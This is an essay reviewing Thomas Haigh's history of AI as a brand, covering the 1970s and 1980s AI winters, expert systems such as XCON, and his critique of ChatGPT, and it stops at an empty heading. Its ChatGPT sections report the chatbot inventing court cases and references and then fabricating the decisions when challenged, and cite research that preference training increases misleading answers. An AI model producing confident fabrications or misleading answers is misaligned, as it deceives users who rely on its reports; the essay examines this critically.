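# Thomas Haigh on past AI booms and the claims made for large language models

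## Who Thomas Haigh is and why he calls artificial intelligence a brand

Thomas Haigh is a historian of computing and a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Between 2023 and 2025 he published a five-part history of artificial intelligence (AI) that compares the current boom with earlier ones. His central claim is that "artificial intelligence" has worked as a brand. Since 1955, he argues, researchers and companies have applied the name to a series of technologies that shared little except the promise that a machine would soon do what human minds do.

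According to his *Vita*, Haigh studied computer science at the University of Manchester from 1991 to 1995 and received a doctorate in the history and sociology of science from the University of Pennsylvania in 2003. His best-known books are *ENIAC in Action* (2016, with Mark Priestley and Crispin Rope), about one of the first electronic computers, and *A New History of Modern Computing* (2021, with Paul Ceruzzi). On a web page called *AI History Project*, he writes that he came to the history of AI "somewhat accidentally". The guest editors of a journal issue invited him to write an essay about how historians have treated AI. The journal's editor rejected it, and Haigh turned the material into a short narrative history.

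Parts of that history appeared as columns in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. *Conjoined Twins* (June 2023) covers the 1950s and 1960s. *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (December 2023) and *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (February 2024) continue the history through the 1980s. *Between the Booms* (November 2024) covers mostly the 1990s, and *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (February 2025) continues up to ChatGPT.

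Haigh's home page lists the book as *The Brand That Wouldn't Die: A History of Artificial Intelligence*, due from MIT Press in 2027. In January 2025 he gave its working title as *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand* in *History of artificial intelligence*, a message to fellow historians. An older version of his home page listed "An Honest History" for 2026. He has continued to make the argument in a podcast interview in January 2026 (TWiT's *Welcome to the Pitt*) and in several appearances that March, including a lecture in Vienna on "AI as a Brand" and a conference keynote on whether speech recognition is AI.

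### The technologies behind the name

For most of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, AI meant symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules to manipulate coded symbols. An early example is the Logic Theorist, which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell devised in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems in logic. The program searched a branching tree of possible proof steps for a path to the theorem, using rules of thumb to decide which branches to drop. People wrote the program's rules in a form anyone could read.

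Neural networks, an approach researchers also call connectionism, learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules of that kind. A neural network is a system of simulated neurons joined by connections, each with a number (a weight) that sets how strongly one neuron affects the next. Training consists of feeding in examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs are correct. The Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. What such a machine learns is stored in the weights taken together, so an engineer cannot inspect it and find a line that states a particular fact.

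A large language model (LLM) is a very big neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer by repeatedly choosing a plausible next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, lets people converse with such a model. "Generative AI" is the wider term for systems that produce text, images or other content from a prompt.

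### The 1955 proposal

John McCarthy, a new assistant professor at Dartmouth College, introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a funding proposal for a workshop the following summer. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the workshop, and about twenty people came, most of them briefly. The proposal was based on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its topics included language, the forming of concepts, "neuron nets" and machines that improve themselves.

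In the first column, Haigh says the new name let researchers at a few elite institutions tie their work to a lofty goal, win support and strengthen their position in the new discipline of computer science. McCarthy later gave another reason, which Haigh quotes in *Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a November 2023 talk in Vienna. McCarthy wanted to get away from "cybernetics", the study of self-steering in animals and machines, and from its founder, Norbert Wiener. He didn't want to follow Wiener as a guru or argue with him. That reason concerns a rivalry between scholars. The money motive is an inference, though a fairly safe one, from the fact that the document was a grant proposal.

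The new name also marked a narrower idea of machine thought. In his popular book *Giant Brains* (1949), Edmund Berkeley had treated every digital computer as a thinking machine, arguing that switches and neurons do the same job. Simon, by contrast, told his students in early 1956, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." To him, a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it ran a payroll. AI came to mean programming computers to do whatever people could do and computers could not yet do.

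Haigh himself points out an awkward consequence of that definition, which is that a task stops counting as intelligence once a method for it works. Chess programs on a phone can beat grandmasters, but few people now call the phone intelligent for it. In his project statement for IWM, a research institute in Vienna, he writes that the promise of AI stays unfulfilled partly because people keep redefining intelligence to exclude what computers become good at.

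### Who decided what counted as AI

Haigh's best evidence that artificial intelligence is a brand, rather than the name of a technique, is that similar techniques often did not share the name. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a route-finding method they needed for a robot called Shakey. A* became part of the AI canon, but Edsger Dijkstra's earlier and closely related algorithm did not, because Dijkstra had no connection with the AI community. Speech recognition is an even clearer example. In the 1970s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, classed its speech programme as AI, while a group at IBM working on the same problem did not think of its work as AI.

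The biggest example is the neural network. The 1955 proposal listed it, and Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as the men now remembered as AI's founders. Then in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Simon and Newell, meanwhile, won general acceptance for the idea that brains and computers are both symbol processors. By the early 1980s the leading AI textbooks had dropped neural networks. Engineering and psychology departments continued the work under names such as "pattern recognition" and later "machine learning". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showcased a practical way to train networks with several layers. In June 2023 Haigh wrote that AI "refers almost exclusively" to neural networks.

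The reversal is real, but Haigh's slides oversimplify it a little by showing the brand as covering only symbolic AI from the 1970s to the 1990s. His own recollections in *Between the Booms* suggest that neural networks had begun to regain a place in AI by the mid-1990s, long before the boom. In 1994, as a student, he helped write a profile of Manchester's AI group. Two of its seven members worked on neural networks, and its professor named neural networks as the latest of perhaps three "islands of success" in AI. A year later, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which soon became the standard one, gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters.

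Haigh opens the same column by correcting the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who called "artificial intelligence" a poor choice of words from the 1950s and proposed "applied statistics" instead. Haigh agrees that the term has always been fuzzy and that most current systems model the statistics of their training data. But Chiang had assumed that the term always referred to a single technique, when the programs that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s were not based on statistics or probability.

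### What a brand does

On one of the Vienna slides, headed "Not Pejorative", Haigh explains that he studies the history of capitalism and takes brands seriously. He also applies the word to his own field, the history of computing, and to ethical investing and "Critical AI", and says that in a sense every discipline is a brand. Calling AI a brand therefore does not by itself distinguish it from other fields, but Haigh argues that AI is unusually vague about its methods and that what it refers to has changed abruptly over time. This is a claim of degree, and it rests on the cases of A*, speech recognition and neural networks.

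The slides then list what brands do. Brands mark ownership, as on cattle, and a small circle controlled the AI brand. All eight people who wrote the seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, for example, had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Brands also sell things, and the AI name sold research projects to funding agencies, degree programmes to students and, during booms, start-ups to investors. Buyers attribute qualities to an object because of its label instead of examining it, so a modest route-planning program was seen as a step towards artificial minds. Finally, brands outlast products. Nokia and IBM dropped the goods that first carried their names, and AI's promoters did much the same with symbolic programs.

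Haigh still considers AI a real discipline. His planned book centres on the tension between the marketing brand and a working subfield of computer science, with its own courses, journals, conferences and textbooks. He calls the subfield's everyday work "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving within an accepted framework. Four of the first eleven people to win the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were AI researchers. One of them, McCarthy, invented the Lisp programming language and garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs.

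As a student, Haigh found his AI classes much like those on databases or operating systems. He saw only later that the database exercises were small versions of methods that worked on real problems, whereas the AI search techniques "would collapse if used in earnest".

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, takes a similar view of the term, but with much less sympathy. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article she completed in January 2026, she calls it a marketing term from its first use, a label that would make McCarthy's assorted problems appeal to a funder. She too recognises AI as a research field, but she also describes it as a parlour trick, an ideology and a way to hide human labour. In her account, "brand" is plainly pejorative.

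Bender argues that putting protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots under one heading creates the illusion of a single flexible technology, and that each system is actually built for a specific purpose. This is true of a protein-folding program but much less true of LLMs. The same model can translate, write software and work through a mathematical problem, and that breadth comes from how engineers train it, not from the heading.

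### Why the old name came back

Names in business computing usually change quickly. Firms bought "electronic data processing" in the 1950s, then "management information systems", and more recently heard a great deal about blockchain and Web 3.0. Vendors coin new names even for old ideas, because people associate an old name with failure or find it dated. AI had disappointed for decades, and neural network researchers already had good names for their work. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge wrote that many of them would be surprised, and possibly irritated, to find it labeled "AI". Haigh thinks this was no longer true by the time Wooldridge's book came out in 2021. He finds it remarkable that new technology was selling under an old name.

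His explanation is science fiction, a subject he has taught and written about. "Machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical and unfamiliar, but everybody knows artificial intelligences from films, novels and games. In the 2025 column he asks readers to imagine that the rebranding had never happened. People who heard that "large language models will kill us all" would then ask "how, exactly?" When the warning is about "artificial intelligence" instead, they fill in the answer from *The Terminator*. He aims the example at industry leaders whose warnings, he suspects, also serve as publicity.

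Haigh seems right that the name affects how persuasive the warnings are, but it has no bearing on whether they are true. His explanation of the switch is plausible but thinly documented. He says he is "convinced" of it but cites no company memo or market research.

His slides also contain a rival explanation. He calls the "cashless society" the closest parallel to AI. It came into fashion in the 1970s, the 1990s and again in the 2010s, and he suggests that its vagueness kept it alive. It did not need a film franchise to last, so perhaps a promise can survive just by being too vague for any single failure to discredit it.

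A further difficulty is that heavy investment came before the return of the name "artificial intelligence". By Haigh's own account, Google, Facebook and Microsoft were already putting billions of dollars into neural networks during the 2010s, in what he calls a frenzy around *machine learning*. A graph in the column shows that phrase overtaking even "computer science" in printed discussion.

### What the name leaves unexplained

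More than a billion people now use AI, and it is hard to see how a brand could account for that. The name may well explain what newcomers expect from a chatbot, including some expectations that mislead them, but it does not explain well why they come back. Amazon's Alexa and ChatGPT both carried the AI label, so the label cannot explain why they fared so differently. By Haigh's account, Alexa lost Amazon tens of billions of dollars. ChatGPT took off within weeks, although OpenAI's executives had thought of it as a "low key research preview" and had named it after engineering jargon, the generative pre-trained transformer.

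Bender offers a more plausible explanation, at least for the initial attraction. People make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, and they do so by reflex even when a machine produced the words. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements back into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, although she is very unlikely to have mistaken it for a film robot. Haigh accepts the point about conversation. But ELIZA never became a tool that people relied on for their work, so fluent conversation cannot fully explain the appeal of today's programs either, which can do much more than ELIZA could.

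Haigh accepts some of this. In a table comparing the two eras, he describes twentieth-century AI as "rarely applied outside lab" and present-day AI as "widely applied on big tech platforms". In the abstract for a November 2025 talk in Milwaukee, he wrote that the brand had "only very recently" come to stand for deployable technologies with broad application and clear, "if somewhat horrifying", purposes.

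## The 1970s and 1980s: which AI bust really happened

Most histories of AI include two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell sharply. In 2023, Haigh quoted Wikipedia as dating them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. He thinks only the second happened, and a heading on his slides from that year reads "The 1990s AI Winter is Real". TWiT's AI-generated web summary of his January 2026 interview, *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, leaves out this distinction and lists among its takeaways that "AI winter" is "mostly a myth".

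### The missing winter of the 1970s

In the usual story, AI's troubles began in Britain in 1973, when the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field for the Science Research Council. British funding collapsed, and sponsors in other countries began to scrutinize AI research more closely.

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh gives the report a smaller role. The Council wanted grounds to stop funding one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, the leading British centre for AI. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and research into how the brain works. He opposed the ambitious work in between, which was supposed to join the two in a new science of machine intelligence. Drawing on the historian Jon Agar, Haigh argues that AI researchers had left themselves open to this attack by presenting narrow programs as steps towards general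 intelligence, because a critic only had to deny the link. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether the dispute about Edinburgh reduced funding anywhere else.

He then looked for signs that the field had shrunk, and found that it had grown. SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI, was the main channel for news and research abstracts in the 1970s. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, in what should have been the depths of the winter, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Google's Ngram viewer, which tracks how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books, shows that mentions of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, and then rose steadily through the 1970s.

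Haigh attributes the insiders' memory of a winter to the unusually generous funding a few laboratories had enjoyed before it. In the 1960s the Pentagon's ARPA gave MIT and Stanford large sums without competitive review or fixed deliverables. By his account, Congress barred the agency in 1973 from funding research with no direct military purpose, and it became DARPA, with a D for Defense. After that the money came with more conditions, and ARPA's support for some projects ended, including the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). The researchers who lost out were also the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs, so their bad years came to stand for everyone's, even though most universities had never had such contracts.

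Membership measures interest, while the usual story is mostly about money. SIGART's own bulletin included in American AI research a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. They could join without ever applying for a grant. Special interest groups were also becoming more important within the ACM, so the other groups would make a better comparison than the ACM as a whole. Ngram counts include hostile mentions as well as friendly ones, and several critics were publishing books against AI at the time. Haigh calls his figures only a "first step" and suggests also measuring enrolments, numbers of researchers, conference attendance and publications, but none of these measures money either.

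A panel at a 1984 AI conference, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), offers a little evidence about funding. An audience member recalled that DARPA had cut speech research severely in the late 1970s, after a five-year project that people saw as a failure. Ron Ohlander of DARPA replied that the bulk of the AI programme had "stayed intact". His reply is weak support for Haigh, because he was not there at the time, was repeating what others had told him, and was trying to reassure the audience.

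More tellingly, none of the speakers mentioned an AI winter that had supposedly ended only four years earlier. They were discussing whether AI might face a winter, but their comparisons were to machine translation, biotechnology and the glut of mathematicians in the late 1960s.

Haigh therefore has a good case that the AI community did not shrink in the 1970s, but the title of his column makes a broader claim. His figures would be consistent with a serious funding squeeze at Edinburgh, at SRI and in speech research, and we would need a year-by-year record of grants to see how far it spread.

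### Turning experts into rules

By the 1970s many researchers had lost faith in general-purpose reasoning programs, because any realistic problem offered far more courses of action than a computer could search through. One response was to write programs that dealt only with a small, simplified world. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis, answered typed English questions about a simulated table covered with coloured blocks. Textbooks printed extracts from its conversation for decades, although Winograd later said that he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program never worked reliably.

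Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford chose narrow but real problems. His expert systems applied rules his team wrote from interviews with specialists. The first, Dendral, worked out the likely structure of chemical compounds, and a later one, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections.

*How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, turned their answers into candidate rules and loaded these into an inference engine, the part of the program that chains rules together. The engineer then ran test cases. When an answer was wrong, the engineer traced the rules that had produced it and asked the specialists what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal the judgement of a skilled professional.

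The standard example was XCON, originally named R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could choose among some 400 components for DEC's VAX computers, so most orders were unique, and somebody had to check that each was complete and that its parts would fit together. DEC had failed several times to automate this job with ordinary programming. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott gives one of his rules in English. A much simplified version is: if the next part to install is a certain kind of terminal interface, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then check that there is panel space for the interface.

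His prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. DEC's experts went through its mistakes with him, and by September it had about 750 rules. The special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In a trial that autumn, the program made 12 easily fixed mistakes on 50 orders. DEC began using it regularly in January 1980.

Haigh says the first release had 480 "configuration rules". McDermott's figure of 750 covers all the program's rules, which may explain the difference. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. A university teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, puts the savings from XCON alone at $25 million, which is compatible with DEC's figure but no better documented.

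### Fear of Japan

Start-ups rushed to sell expert system software, and MIT alone produced two companies making expensive workstations for Lisp, the main AI programming language. Governments then added far more money. Japan's well-publicised Fifth Generation project aimed, among other things, to build computers that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum, who was not a neutral judge because he had cofounded three companies, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless their government invested massively in expert systems.

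DARPA returned to AI on a large scale in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Galanos describes it in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* as a ten-year, $1 billion programme. Its planners assumed that expert systems, computer vision and language understanding already worked well enough in principle, and that faster hardware would make them ready for large-scale use. They chose self-driving vehicles as a test case.

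Haigh considers Cyc the most ambitious project of the period. Doug Lenat wanted to give it the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked, enough for it to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He estimated that entering this knowledge would take about 2,000 years of human work. The money came from the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an industrial consortium the US government backed to counter Japan.

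Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but those figures are hard to believe for Cyc alone. Four hundred people would have completed Lenat's 2,000 person-years of work in five years, yet Cyc spent about a decade at MCC without reaching its goal. The money would also have equalled half the budget of Strategic Computing. Haigh cites no source for either figure, and both more probably describe the whole consortium, which had other research programmes to fund.

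### The warning of 1984

Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) introduced the 1984 panel. He described a worst case for the next five years, which he thought unlikely. Strategic Computing would collapse, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every start-up would fail and the big companies would lose interest. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects, because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

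John McDermott, another panelist, doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He argued that customers with inflated hopes would become better informed and keep paying for a technology that did some useful things. Roger Schank of Yale described how the cuts might happen. He said large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups failed to deliver, company presidents would complain at the highest level of the Defense Department, and research would suffer.

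The questions that followed make Schank's fear look reasonable. One person asked for successful expert systems other than R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott named several, but he could not say how much anyone used the ones outside DEC or what they saved. Four years into the boom, the evidence that expert systems paid for themselves still came largely from one program at one company. Another questioner, from a very large corporation, said that its AI group was trying to drop the term "AI" and to talk of "knowledge systems" instead of expert systems, so the renaming had started before the bust.

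### How the boom ended

Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was taking place "just as described". DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Budget cuts under Reagan further shrank the Strategic Computing programme, and the agency's leaders turned to high-performance numerical computing. Galanos, citing the standard history of the programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, recounts that a 1989 proposal to continue it replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" among its goals.

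Companies bought expert systems that were supposed to replace scarce experts, then found they had to hire new experts to keep the rules up to date. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Haigh argues that few companies could afford this, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

The 59 people may still have been a reasonable bargain for DEC. Even at $200,000 each, a generous figure for 1989, they would have cost less than $12 million a year, against savings that the company put at more than $40 million. Firms that copied DEC without having such a large and repetitive problem to solve would have had similar costs and much smaller savings.

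Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which reached the market at about the same time. Relational databases store information in linked tables and let users ask for what they want without specifying how to find it. They too began as a bold idea that many people thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and at the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with university connections sold the software. The work also won a Turing Award. Unlike expert systems, relational databases became standard in business, and Oracle, the best-known vendor, is still one of the world's most successful companies.

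Haigh attributes the failure of expert systems to the skills customers had to develop. Databases also need specialist staff, so this can't be the whole explanation. A likelier difference is that the same database methods work for payrolls, stock lists and airline bookings, whereas rules for configuring a VAX are useless for anything else. Each new expert system required new interviews with experts and added more special cases that somebody would have to maintain.

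The decline is clear in the same kinds of evidence that show none for the 1970s. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. In Google's Ngram data on books, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, and then both fell steeply. By 2010, mentions of AI had fallen to less than a third of their peak. Because the Ngram data show the later bust, the rise they show in the 1970s is stronger evidence against a bust in that decade than it would be on its own.

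Haigh also points out that no AI researcher won a Turing Award from 1995 to 2010, but this is poor evidence of a winter. None won from 1976 to 1993 either, which includes the whole boom, and Feigenbaum received his award in 1994, after his industry had collapsed.

"Just as described" is a little too strong, because Haigh notes several exceptions. Speech research at DARPA went well. Cyc survived and moved to a private company in 1994. Universities kept their AI courses and established staff, although grants became harder to get. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

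### What grew in the winter

Companies kept automating decisions with coded rules in the 1990s but called it "business logic". Within AI, the loss of faith in the old methods made room for others. In *The History of AI*, his slides for a later workshop in Vienna, Haigh separates three changes that are easy to confuse.

One was the turn to probability. Earlier programs had mostly treated statements as true or false. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, the subject of his 1988 book, use degrees of belief instead. Human experts define the links, say between a disease and its symptoms, and the program revises its probabilities as evidence comes in. Each link represents a relationship a person can name, so the program can show how it reached a conclusion. The approach did not need huge collections of data.

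In his Communications of the ACM column on the 1990s, Haigh illustrates the difficulty of language processing with two sentences he remembers from his student days: "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To identify "flies" as a verb in the first and a noun in the second, a program would seem to need the information that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM avoided this problem by using a hidden Markov model. They estimated from a large body of sample text how likely one word was to follow another, and used those estimates to guess what a speaker had said.

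Much of their text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing, and by the end of the decade Dragon NaturallySpeaking could take dictation on a home computer.

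The third change was neural networks, which still mostly went by other names. Researchers at Bell Labs trained them to read handwritten digits, at first with examples from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines. Neural network researchers had their own conference from 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI meeting.

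Galanos objects to the metaphor of winter because it suggests that the technology lay dormant. He quotes Roland and Shiman, who concluded that AI as a grand plan did fall into a winter, but that pieces of it, including some from Strategic Computing, ended up in cars, medical devices and consumer electronics. The objection also applies to Haigh's book data, which count the phrase "artificial intelligence", so part of the fall in the 1990s must reflect people doing similar work under other names. Still, start-ups did fail and researchers did lose grants. "Winter" fairly describes what happened to the name and to symbolic AI, but it is misleading for the research that led to today's systems.

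### The two eras compared

The table below, slightly reworded from Haigh's final Communications of the ACM column, compares the AI of the 1970s to 1990s with today's AI.

| | 20th-century AI | 21st-century AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Huge | Spectacular |
| Hardware | The fastest computers available | The fastest computers available |
| What the name covers | An arbitrary set of technologies | An arbitrary set of technologies |
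| Connection to human thought | Loose | Loose |
| Where the work happens | Mostly universities | Mostly companies |
| Who pays | Governments | Investors |
| Approach | Symbolic | Neural networks |
| Main technique | Searching with rules of thumb | Statistical prediction |
| Source of the rules | People write them | The system trains itself on masses of data |
| Where the knowledge is | In explicit code | Spread across connection weights |
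| Use | Rare outside the laboratory | Wide, on big technology platforms |
| Usual criticism | Empty hype | Too powerful, biased and in the hands of a few rich companies |

The row on funding oversimplifies, since Haigh's account of the 1980s has private investors backing expert system companies alongside governments. Today's boom resembles that one mostly in how people promote AI, and much of what went wrong in the 1980s is different now. Neural networks do not depend on engineers interviewing specialists and writing down rules one by one, and they were commercially useful in ordinary products well before ChatGPT. Maintaining them still takes costly specialists and regular retraining, but the same methods carry over from one problem to the next, which XCON's rules never did.

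Haigh concedes that his long story of disappointment ends in the 2010s, when the surprises started coming "on the upside". The first signs came in 2009, when Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students took only months to match a speech transcription system that Microsoft had spent over ten years developing. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Hinton's group, easily won an image recognition contest against specialised programs that their makers had refined for years. DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, then built a program that played the board game Go at the highest level, and its later work on protein folding earned a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024.

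## ChatGPT as an "engine of bullshit", and how that judgement has held up

Haigh is much harder on ChatGPT than on the neural networks of the 2010s. In his last *Communications of the ACM* column, from February 2025, he suggests that we think of large language models as "engines of bullshit", a play on *Engines of Logic*, Martin Davis's book about the mathematical origins of the computer. Haigh uses "bullshit" in a precise sense defined by a philosopher, and he makes a specific claim about how the programs work.

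### Imitation and invention

Haigh argues that an LLM writes pastiches of its training text. Where that text contains a strong pattern, the pastiche is probably true, so ChatGPT can reliably name the days of the week or the first US president. When a question is less common, it still writes sentences of the right general form, but some of their facts may be out of date, misleading or invented. The original ChatGPT did not search the web and had no database of facts. Haigh adds that it never admitted ignorance and that it fabricated evidence when challenged.

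The lawyer Steven Schwartz became famous in 2023 for submitting a brief full of well-formatted references to court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the opposing lawyers challenged the references, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it made those up as well. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, described "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". Two researchers, Alkaissi and McFarlane, tried ChatGPT for academic writing that year. It gave them five references for its claims about biology, but none of the papers existed, and the database numbers attached to them belonged to unrelated papers.

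These cases fit Haigh's explanation well. Citations have a rigid form, which a program can learn from millions of examples, but the details of any one case may appear in the training data only a few times or not at all.

### HAL, ELIZA and the Turing test

Haigh thinks the name "artificial intelligence" made such errors more dangerous. Intelligent computers in science fiction may be murderous, but they are usually excessively logical and careful with facts. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, boasts that "No 9000 computer has ever made a mistake." In Haigh's account, people like Schwartz expected ChatGPT to understand the question, look up the facts and report them.

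This is plausible, but Haigh has no evidence of what Schwartz was thinking. A chatbot's text box looks a lot like a search engine's, and someone who had never heard of AI could have made the same mistake.

He has better support for his claim that people readily credit a program with intelligence if it can converse. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge is no better at telling the two apart than at telling a woman from a man pretending to be one. In the 1960s ELIZA impressed people with a simple imitation of a psychotherapist. By the 1990s chatbots were competing for prize money in regular Turing tests.

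By then AI textbooks had dropped the test, after the field's early predictions proved embarrassing. Dijkstra thought that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. Wooldridge called ELIZA the ancestor of internet chatbots and wrote that chatbots of this kind "are not AI". Haigh enjoys the irony that chatbots now define AI for most users and investors. But Wooldridge was describing programs that mostly ran on canned scripts, so his remark does not count against LLMs.

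### Whether a program can bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote *On Bullshit*, a surprise bestseller in 2005. In Haigh's summary, bullshitting means speaking confidently without caring whether what you say is true. It differs from lying because a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it.

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, had made the same charge at length in 2024. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which includes an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has a mind. Without intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from a design meant to produce convincing rather than accurate text. They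 also object to the word "hallucination", because it suggests that something has gone wrong, when a false answer comes from the same process as a true one.

Routledge (2025) replies in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, and nobody calls that bullshit. Routledge also argues that a program can track the truth indirectly, as a compass helps us find geographic north by responding only to the Earth's magnetic field. For example, the word most likely to follow "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

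The point about motives is mostly a dispute over Frankfurt's word, and it wouldn't undermine Haigh's warning to users. The compass objection is stronger, although Haigh half accepts it when he says that strong patterns usually produce true sentences. A compass also becomes unreliable near the magnetic pole, which is roughly what Haigh says happens to ChatGPT on uncommon questions.

Other contributors try to define bullshit without a speaker. *The Polite Liar* (2025) defends "bullshit without bullshitter", which covers any process that rewards statements for seeming convincing, regardless of accuracy. Whether an LLM qualifies then depends on its training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth, and reports that the index rises with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards answers people like.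 Models trained this way also made more statements that were true but misleading. If so, the problem comes only partly from imitating the training text, and developers could presumably reduce the rest by changing what they reward.

Another philosopher suggests asking whether anything checked the answer before the user saw it. Plain next-word prediction is always bullshitting by this standard, even when the result is true, but a model with a working check is not. In October 2023 that philosopher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond, and got a detailed story about a garden party. A month later the same question got the reply that there was no record of such an incident. This seems the most useful version of the charge, because it lets us identify which systems it applies to.

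### The Monty Hall test

Haigh's own evidence that ChatGPT was "just faking it" comes from a famous puzzle about a game show. One of three doors has a car behind it, and the other two have goats. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where everything is, opens door 3 to show a goat and lets you switch to door 2 if you want.

Switching doubles your chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3, assuming the host always shows a goat behind a door you didn't pick and always offers the swap. Switching loses only if your first pick is the car, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, the car is behind one of the other two doors, and the host has to open the one with the goat, so the door he leaves closed has the car.

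ChatGPT explained this correctly when Haigh gave it the usual wording. He then wrote six variants, each differing by a word or two, in which switching would not help. ChatGPT recommended switching for all six.

| Haigh's change | Right answer | ChatGPT's reason for switching |
|---|---|---|
| The host offers you door 3, the open one with the goat | Stay: door 1 has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, and door 3 has none | The chance for door 3 has risen to 2/3 |
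| Door 3 turns out to hide the car | No difference: both closed doors hide goats | The chance for door 2 has risen to 2/3 |
| All three doors hide goats | No difference | One goat is a prize, the other doors hide nothing of value, and switching makes the prize likelier |
| One door hides a goat and two hide cars | No difference: the host has revealed the only goat, so both closed doors hide cars | Switching improves the odds |
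| You want to win a goat | Stay: door 1 hides a goat with a chance of 2/3, door 2 with a chance of 1/3 | Switching gives you the best chance of the car |
| There are only two doors, and the host opens door 2 to show the goat | Stay: the car must be behind door 1 | The chance for door 2 has risen to 1, against 1/2 for door 1 |

The goat-lover's version is the most interesting failure. It needs the same calculation as the original, and ChatGPT seems to have got that right, but it gave advice for winning the wrong prize.

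This experiment is very informal. Haigh does not name the version of ChatGPT or say how many times he tried each prompt, and a chatbot's answers can vary from one run to the next. All six variants come from one puzzle. A program might also treat a small change as a typing error and so answer the familiar question, although ChatGPT's self-contradictory explanations make that hard to believe. Haigh also did not try the variants on people, some of whom would surely have said "switch" out of habit.

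### Altered puzzles in 2025 and 2026

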